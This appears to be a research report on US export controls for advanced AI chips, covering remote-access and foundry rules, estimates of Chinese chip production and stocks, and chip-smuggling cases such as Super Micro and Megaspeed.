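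The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share computing work over a network, so an operator cannot split one large cluster between two buildings and count each separately. A customer might still rent just under the limit from several unrelated operators. That would be awkward for training, where chips must exchange data constantly, but would work well for inference, where each copy of a model can run on its own.

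The controls also cover chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Sites that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

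Companies do most of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The supplier must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence. These checks don't show what the chips are computing, and a determined customer could hide its ownership behind several companies.

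BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for an online shop or videos for a social network. It reasons that these do not pose the same security threat. The exemption may be hard to police, because a company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both runs recommender systems and develops large AI models, and the same chips can be used for either.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. BIS can add other countries, and it threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for those that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister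 had just said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia enforces this requirement, it will have some of the records needed for a chip register.

The rule's legal basis is not fully settled. BIS presents the rule as an extension of its existing controls and maintains that the 2023 rules already barred many of these rental arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". BIS had also backed a bill to give it explicit power over remote access, which suggests that officials doubted whether existing law was enough. The rule also originated outside BIS. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government.

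### Checks at the foundry

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found a processor die that TSMC had made. American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The die matched a design that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company with links to the bitcoin-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

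CSIS reported in 2025 that government officials believed TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that all had reached Huawei. A newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so the stock was enough for a million of those chips before packaging losses. TSMC had the design files and made every wafer, so it almost certainly knew the dies were large and advanced, but it apparently did not know who would end up with them.

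TPP is of limited help in such cases because it describes a finished chip at its rated speed, while a foundry makes dies that someone else may package later. A dishonest customer can understate the planned speed or claim the design is for something other than AI. BIS therefore based its next rule on facts that a foundry can check itself.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries and packaging companies presume that any processor from a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. They need a licence wherever an AI chip would need one, unless they can overcome the presumption. The rule gave them three ways to do so:

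- The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has vetted it and put it on a list, or "authorised", a temporary status for companies from trusted places.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the transistor count.

The count is an estimate:

transistors ≈ die area × transistors per square millimetre on that process

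If the package contains several dies, the company adds up their transistor counts. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to about 330 square millimetres. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres is well below the limit. An AI die of 800 square millimetres would have about 72 billion transistors and exceed it, whatever the customer said about its purpose. The rule also allowed for a higher limit in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory, since the transistor counts of ordinary processors are growing too.

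The packaging check exists because a foundry cannot tell from one small die how many others it will be packaged with. A customer could order dies of 20 billion transistors each and have someone else combine four of them. The packager sees the whole chip, including any high-bandwidth memory.

In April 2026, BIS (2026) gave designers more time to apply for approval, moving the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant may count as authorised for 180 days, so BIS can vet it without immediately stopping its production.

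The November 2026 rule narrowed the other routes. Foundries and packagers can no longer rely as freely on a low transistor count when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that designers cannot become authorised unless they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of US partner countries. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

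BIS was trying to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, describes the approved-packager route as a fast track that foundries used for such customers. Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies may now lose business or face delays. Some honest small designers will have the same problems, because a new company with few public records can look much like a shell company.

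These checks are the closest American rules come to monitoring chip production. They take place at a small number of companies before a chip enters the market, and they use physical facts about the die as well as the buyer's promises. A foundry that follows them knows who designed each advanced processor, what process it used, how large the die is, and often where it will be packaged. The foundry must also report to BIS on its business with authorised designers.

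These records still fall well short of material accountancy. BIS does not ask for a full balance of wafers started, good dies, rejects and finished chips, so it could not tell from them whether a foundry had understated its yield. Nvidia, AMD and other large designers are on the approved list, so the largest flows of AI chips get the least scrutiny at this stage. The US government could get much closer to a register by requiring foundries to report every batch of large advanced dies, whoever designed them. The register would still leave out SMIC, which makes China's own AI chips and has no reason to report to BIS.

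### Bills before Congress

BIS can tighten or relax all of these rules without a vote in Congress, so several lawmakers want to write some of them into law. In mid-January 2026, the House overwhelmingly passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill was still a proposal when the November rule came out. If it became law, the new rule would be harder to challenge in court and easier for later administrations to defend.

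The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill on congressional review of chip sales in January 2026. A separate proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to support location checks.

The main proposal on chipmaking tools is the MATCH Act, introduced in the spring of 2026. It would press allies to match American restrictions within a set period and extend American controls to their companies' sales if they did not. This would close much of the gap between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules, but Washington could lose the goodwill of the two governments whose cooperation it most needs. Any of these bills that has not passed both houses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

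## How well can outsiders measure fab capacity, chip output and processor advances?

People outside China have to estimate how many AI chips SMIC makes, because SMIC does not send BIS its production records. Analysts' estimates are quite accurate for some companies. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's recent sales are within about 15 per cent of the totals disclosed by Nvidia's chief executive. But estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000, because Huawei does not publish its AI chip sales and SMIC does not publish its yields.

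### Machines, buildings and electricity

A fab cannot expand without buying machines, and most of the companies that sell them publish accounts. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, an article from Nikkei Asia, reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each earned more than 30 per cent of its fiscal 2025 sales in China, nearly $19 billion in all. Chinese customs recorded only about $2 billion of chip tools arriving directly from the United States. The figures differ partly because the companies also build tools in Singapore and Malaysia, so an analyst who looked only at direct American shipments would miss most of the machines.

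Toolmakers' sales figures don't show which fab has the machines or whether they are running. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking tools in 2022 and $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Chinese chipmakers also stockpile tools, which count as sales but add no capacity until they are installed.

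Satellite images can show a new fab under construction, and its floor area limits how many tools will fit inside. They can't show which tools have arrived, what node the fab runs or how many of its dies work. Patel and colleagues report very large new cleanrooms under construction for Huawei's network of companies. This is good evidence that the network intends to expand production, but only weak evidence of how many chips it makes.

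Customs records are most informative when analysts compare the exporting country's figures with the importing country's. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how customs offices classify goods and decide where they came from.

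Electricity is a better guide to data centres than to fabs, since many of a fab's pumps and air filters run whatever it is making. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, disclosed both its chip count and its power capacity at the end of 2023 and 2024. From the increase over the year, Epoch AI worked out how much power each added chip needed, including its share of the other equipment:

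290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 chips ≈ 1,470 watts per chip

CoreWeave gave quarterly power figures for 2025 but no chip counts. Epoch AI estimated the likely mix of chips, allowed for the higher power consumption of newer models, and concluded that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 chips. As a check, it calculated that the whole fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The method depends on knowing roughly which chips are installed. A B300, one of the newer Blackwell models, needs about 2,260 watts on the same basis, so the same power supply can run far fewer B300s than older chips.

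### From wafers to finished chips

Suppose an analyst has somehow learned that a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 64 complete dies of 800 square millimetres. How many of them work depends on the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If flaws fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−die area × defect density)

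where e is about 2.718. At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, a die of 8 square centimetres has 0.8 flaws on average, and about 45 per cent of dies have none. Doubling the defect density cuts the yield to about 20 per cent.

| Flaws per cm² | Yield | Good dies a month | Two-die chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 290,000 | 145,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| 0.26 | 12% | 80,000 | 40,000 |

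The defect density in the last row comes from an Epoch AI example that assumes 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. All three densities are plausible for a fab that publishes nothing, and the highest estimate of output is more than three times the lowest. The formula slightly underestimates output, because manufacturers can sell some damaged dies as slower chips.

Memory supply can narrow this range a good deal. A chip needs both its dies and its stacks of HBM, so output can't exceed the smaller of two numbers:

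chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

If the manufacturer can get 400,000 stacks a month and each chip needs eight, it can finish at most 50,000 chips a month. In the first two rows of the table, it has more good dies than it can use, so it makes 50,000 chips. In the last row, it runs out of dies at 40,000. The limit on stacks narrows the range of possible output from 40,000–145,000 chips to 40,000–50,000, even though the analyst still doesn't know the yield. Losses in packaging would lower all these figures.

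The same reasoning applies to the leading companies. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processor dies, limited global AI chip output in 2025.

### Working back from revenue

Analysts can estimate how many AI chips a company sold by dividing its reported revenue from them by their average price. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia sold 4 million H100-generation chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's revenue model puts sales up to October 2025 at 4.3 million of those chips and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwells, compared with Huang's figures of 4 million and 3 million.

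The estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, was much further off. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* put the stock at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million, inferred largely from one very large project. After Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, well below the bottom of the range. The error was this large even though Amazon was not trying to hide its output from a rival state, so ranges for Chinese companies probably deserve even less trust.

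Some Chinese output is still easy to estimate. Cambricon, a listed Chinese designer of AI chips, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025 in its annual report. Epoch AI used the report's revenue breakdown to subtract about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, leaving about 110,000 for data centres. Each has roughly a quarter of an H100's rated speed, so together they equal fewer than 30,000 H100s.

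Analysts have to rely on press reports for Huawei. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a Financial Times estimate that Huawei's AI chips could bring in $12 billion in 2026. That would be 1.5 million chips at an average price of $8,000, but only 750,000 at $16,000. Huawei doesn't publish the average price, and its models differ greatly in memory and cost, so revenue alone doesn't show how many chips it sells.

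### Epoch AI's census

Epoch AI has combined these methods into a census of the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the census covers 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to named owners. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and owners it couldn't identify.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million units chips, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls this roughly a quarter of the world's total. The 20.2 million figure therefore measures computing power rather than the number of physical chips.

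Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres containing about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for the largest sites and used only public sources, so a government with spies and access to company records could presumably find more.

Outsiders have less information about China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) use Epoch AI's data on computing clusters but treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems. Outsiders can still measure individual sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

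### How many AI chips China has

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts China's stock of AI chips at 4.6 million at the end of 2025, compared with 1.12 million in the census. Most of the difference arises because the two sources count different things.

| | CSIS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Physical chips of any speed | H100-equivalents |
| Basis | Projected deliveries to the end of 2025 | Estimated sales to the end of 2025 |
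| Nvidia chips | 2.69 million | About 400,000 |
| Huawei chips | 1.9 million | About 710,000 |
| Total | 4.6 million | About 1.1 million |

The largest group in CSIS's Nvidia total is 1.9 million chips of the H20 class. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), so if all of them were H20s, they would equal about 285,000 H100s by that measure. Huawei's older chips also equal a smaller number of H100s.

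The rest of the difference comes from timing. CSIS projected future deliveries, some of which probably never happened because Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. For Huawei, CSIS projected 1.9 million chips over 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI's later estimates for those years total about 1.25 million. CSIS's own figures are also slightly inconsistent, as one of its headings gives China 4.8 million.

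A customs officer inspecting shipments needs to know the number of physical chips, while someone asking how large a model China could train needs to know its computing power. The choice of measure also affects how large the US lead appears. The United States has about three times as many AI chips as China by CSIS's count, but Google alone has more than four times China's computing power by Epoch AI's measure.

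Both totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They also leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's newer estimate, based on customs records, is that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China, including chips made there. The share in the ownership data is just over 5 per cent, but the two are not directly comparable because the customs estimate covers a different period and follows where chips ended up. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

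### What Huawei and SMIC make

The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, but other estimates are much higher. The investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, as did Mizuho Securities, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 by adding up stocks of dies and memory.

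| Estimate | Ascend chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, for 2025 | 200,000 | May count only chips with no foreign parts |
| Bernstein, for 2025 | 700,000 | Method not public |
| Mizuho, for 2025 | 700,000 | Method not public |
| Patel and colleagues, for 2025 | 805,000 | Dies and memory available |
| Epoch AI, for 2025 | 800,000 | Other analysts' estimates, mainly Patel and colleagues' |
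| Patel and colleagues, forecast for 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese-made HBM only |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | 1.5 million | Each source of memory added up |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 closely matches that of Patel and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because one estimate largely follows the other. The Commerce Department's figure may be much lower because, as Epoch AI suggests, it counts only chips made entirely within China, and Huawei was still using foreign parts in 2025. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and that China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of American controls and their enforcement. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the 910C, uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million chips. Huawei's chip shipments in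 2025 are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese fabs could make.

The two estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of at least five, and the memory assumptions explain most of it. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026 and warned that without more foreign memory Huawei couldn't make even a million chips. Epoch AI's 1.5 million consists of:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory that is not HBM.
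- 430,000 older chips using foreign HBM, either left over from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled HBM.

Huawei got around the expected ceiling mainly by designing a chip that does not need HBM. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference. Huawei now sells the chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's text, because prefill depends less on memory speed. A ceiling estimated from the supply of one component no longer applies once designers find a substitute.

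Even the estimates for chips with Chinese HBM agree partly by coincidence. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips need four stacks each, or about a million stacks before losses, while Patel and colleagues assumed eight per chip. Epoch AI's total also relies on press reports. The 750,000 figure comes from Huawei's reported plans, and Epoch AI describes its smuggling estimates as highly speculative. Still, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if these estimates were wrong by a large margin. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of its estimate for Nvidia, and the share reaches only 6 per cent at the extremes of its ranges.

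SMIC's capacity is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. They add that Huawei is building its own fabs, which by some reports could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. If so, a forecast for SMIC alone would leave out more than half of China's advanced capacity.

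The yield formula gives an estimate of how much of that capacity Huawei needs. The dies in its newest chip, the Ascend 950, measure about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 in the 910C. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, the smaller size raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, and about 140 dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies, so SMIC would have to start about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of its estimated capacity. At half that yield, it would need 12 per cent. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips take up some of the rest, but these low shares support the view that memory limits Huawei more than wafers do.

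Mizuho's estimate of a 30 per cent yield for the 910C is a little better than this calculation assumes. If the estimate refers to single dies, it implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. CSIS expects Chinese manufacturers to hide their capacity and yields, so outsiders may not be able to tell which figure is right.

### Gains in chip performance

Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, so their improvement is much easier to measure than Chinese output. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines the data-centre chips that Nvidia released from the mid-2000s to 2025. The chips' speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, speed grows about 130-fold in a decade, and memory size and bandwidth grow about eightfold.

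Huang's law, a popular claim named after Nvidia's chief executive, suggests much faster progress. It compares older chips' speed on 16-bit numbers with newer chips' speed on 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement, and they doubt that chip designers can keep shortening the numbers. TPP largely avoids the problem because it multiplies speed by the numbers' length in bits.

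Arithmetic speed alone can understate progress, because how well hardware runs inference also depends on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI has built an index that accounts for all three. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only TPP, which measures arithmetic speed, would have missed much of the increase.

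The gap between Huawei and Nvidia also depends on the measure. On 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is rated at 6.75 times the speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the better version of the 950. Software widens the gap in practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

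Teardowns can identify a chip's node and often its manufacturer. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so the chip was partly evidence of stockpiling, not only of Chinese manufacturing. Epoch AI puts the transistor density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use.

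Analysts who track only SMIC's process nodes could underestimate advances in Huawei's processors. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20 per cent. Most of the gain, if Huawei achieves it, would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

A teardown also comes late because someone has to obtain a chip first, and one chip doesn't show the yield or how many were made. CSIS expects the United States to learn of some major Chinese advances a year or two after they happen. Foundries know much earlier because they receive the design before they make the first chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using both designs and independent teardowns to monitor whether new chips are improving. This would require the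 foundries' cooperation.

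## How many controlled chips have reached China, and how was it discovered?

Smugglers had probably taken several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Nobody has counted them, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. The range is wide largely because it depends on guesses about undetected smuggling. Smuggling is only one of three ways in which Chinese companies gain access to American-designed chips, and people often confuse them in public debate.

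Some chips are legal to sell to China. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the H20 needed a licence. Officials have since licensed sales of the H200.

Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad, which was generally legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts rented chips at two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In April ChinaTalk had estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so the rented share would be about 1.1 million.

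Diversion is the illegal route to China. Someone gives a false customer or destination, and the chips physically enter the country without a licence.

Evidence that a Chinese developer used a banned chip does not show how the developer got access to it. Will DePue, who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, examined the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese developers. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz reports strong signs that the best-known models were trained on Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. But the developers could have rented those chips legally in Malaysia.

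### Estimates of diverted chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate of how many controlled chips had reached China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI later built on CNAS's method. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a figure in units of electrical power, which Tom's Hardware tried to convert into chips in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

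| Source | Period | Estimate | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Alleged diversions and sales inside China |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024–2025, through Malaysia only | More than $3 billion | None given | Mismatch between customs records |
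| SemiAnalysis, November 2026 | "Recent years" | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Its own model of chip shipments |

CNAS assumed two kinds of smuggling operation: shell companies that buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, and cloud companies that buy large numbers, supposedly for their own data centres, and send some on to China. The researchers simulated many combinations of the number of operations and the number of chips each one moved. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that these data are probably unreliable.

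Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total from both ends. In simplified form, the calculation for the supply end is

diverted chips = chips in known allegations × share that reached China ÷ share of diversion that comes to light

Known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those reached China and a quarter of all diversion is discovered, the total reaching China is about 560,000. That total falls to 176,000 if 80 per cent of diversion is discovered, and rises to 1.4 million if 10 per cent is. Epoch AI's full calculation, which weighs the cases separately, gives a similar estimate of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the discovery rate for chips, so Epoch AI's central guess of a quarter draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

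Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so new evidence about either could change the estimate greatly. The allegations with the firmest legal basis involve far fewer chips. For instance, according to a plea deal, the company Hao Global sent 1,776 H100s that probably reached China.

Epoch AI's estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. American newspapers found 70 to 100 vendors in 2024, and Epoch AI follows CNAS in assuming that a vendor might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between the two results is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they draw on some of the same cases and both rely on very rough guesses. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 isn't independent either, because it starts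 from CNAS's figures for 2024.

The market is easier to observe than to measure. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in three months. Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025), a Norwegian summary of the investigation, reports that racks of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $500,000 each, 50 per cent more than in the United States. Because the premium is only 50 per cent, the chips are probably not very hard to smuggle. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market with no shortage of stock. Vendors could advertise openly because selling these chips is legal inside China.

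Documents confirm far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found records of 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought from July 2025 through January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in the available records and considers the totals almost certainly too low.

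Customs records suggest a much larger trade. According to Epoch AI, the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. At about $31,000 a chip, the average implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, that would be nearly 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is the hardest to assess because SemiAnalysis hasn't disclosed how many chips it counted or how it converted them into power. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20. Tom's Hardware divides it by the rated power of the chip alone and gets 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. If the figure also includes power for servers, cooling and other equipment, the count would be about 1 million chips at the 1,470 watts per chip that Epoch AI calculated for CoreWeave, or about 660,000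 at the 2,260 watts a newer B300 needs.

Those lower counts equal roughly 1 million to 1.7 million H100s, around the top of Epoch AI's range. Tom's Hardware's reading gives 2 million to almost 4 million, well above that range. Part of the difference could be real growth, because SemiAnalysis published almost a year after the period Epoch AI covers. SemiAnalysis also claims that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, but Thomas notes in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit* that it offered no evidence for this claim.

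### The prosecutions

By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reported that federal agents in California arrested two Chinese nationals in August 2025 and accused them of sending chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. Their company, ALX Solutions, opened in 2022, shortly after the first controls. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, dates the alleged exports to between October 2022 and July 2025. If those dates are right, the scheme ran for almost three years before the arrests, and the first chips could have been in use in China for most of that time.

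Purchase records helped expose the alleged smuggling. Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips* reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and declared that the customers were in Singapore and Japan. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* reports that Nvidia told CNBC the case "shows that smuggling is a nonstarter" and that the company sells mainly to well-known partners who help enforce the rules. But Super Micro, which sold ALX the chips, is one of those partners.

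A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, including one of its founders, with allegedly arranging the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that was passing them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million of servers to China, all shipped in April and May 2025, 10 or 11 months before the charges. Prosecutors also allege that most of the $2.5 billion went there. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company well before the case became public. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that the scheme allegedly deceived an on-site inspection.

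Taiwanese authorities found another alleged scheme by accident while investigating drug smuggling. In August 2026 they charged people connected with several companies, including Nvidia and Super Micro, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors say that the paperwork listed Japan as the destination and that 74 of the servers reached China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* values those 74 at roughly $40 million.

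On 1 October 2026, US agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server company in California. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false information about the final user. Some contained A100s and H100s, and others contained high-end graphics cards sold mainly for gaming. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigators reconstructed the Earthmade and ALX shipments from shipping and payment records months or years later.

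### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest company under suspicion, but no criminal charges against it have been announced. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner that November, which gave it access to the newest chips. According to Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*, customs records show that Megaspeed had brought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia by November 2025, including at least 136,000 AI chips.

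Megaspeed may have used much of that hardware for its rental business, since Chinese companies such as Alibaba rented computing power from its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Smuggling is suspected partly because Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Some of the missing chips may have been in transit, in storage or with another legitimate owner. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

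The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its monitoring. That September, American officials visited a Malaysian data centre belonging to a Megaspeed subsidiary and found some of the chips still in boxes. This made them suspect the chips might be headed for China, but they had no firm evidence, according to UDN's summary of a New York Times investigation.

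MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents carried out a check in Singapore with local authorities and interviewed the executive Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed's purchases became widely known only in October 2025, through a New York Times report described in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

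The two departments published this history on 17 November 2026. They promised to pursue Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred", according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The US government blacklisted the company later that month, roughly two years after the investigation began.

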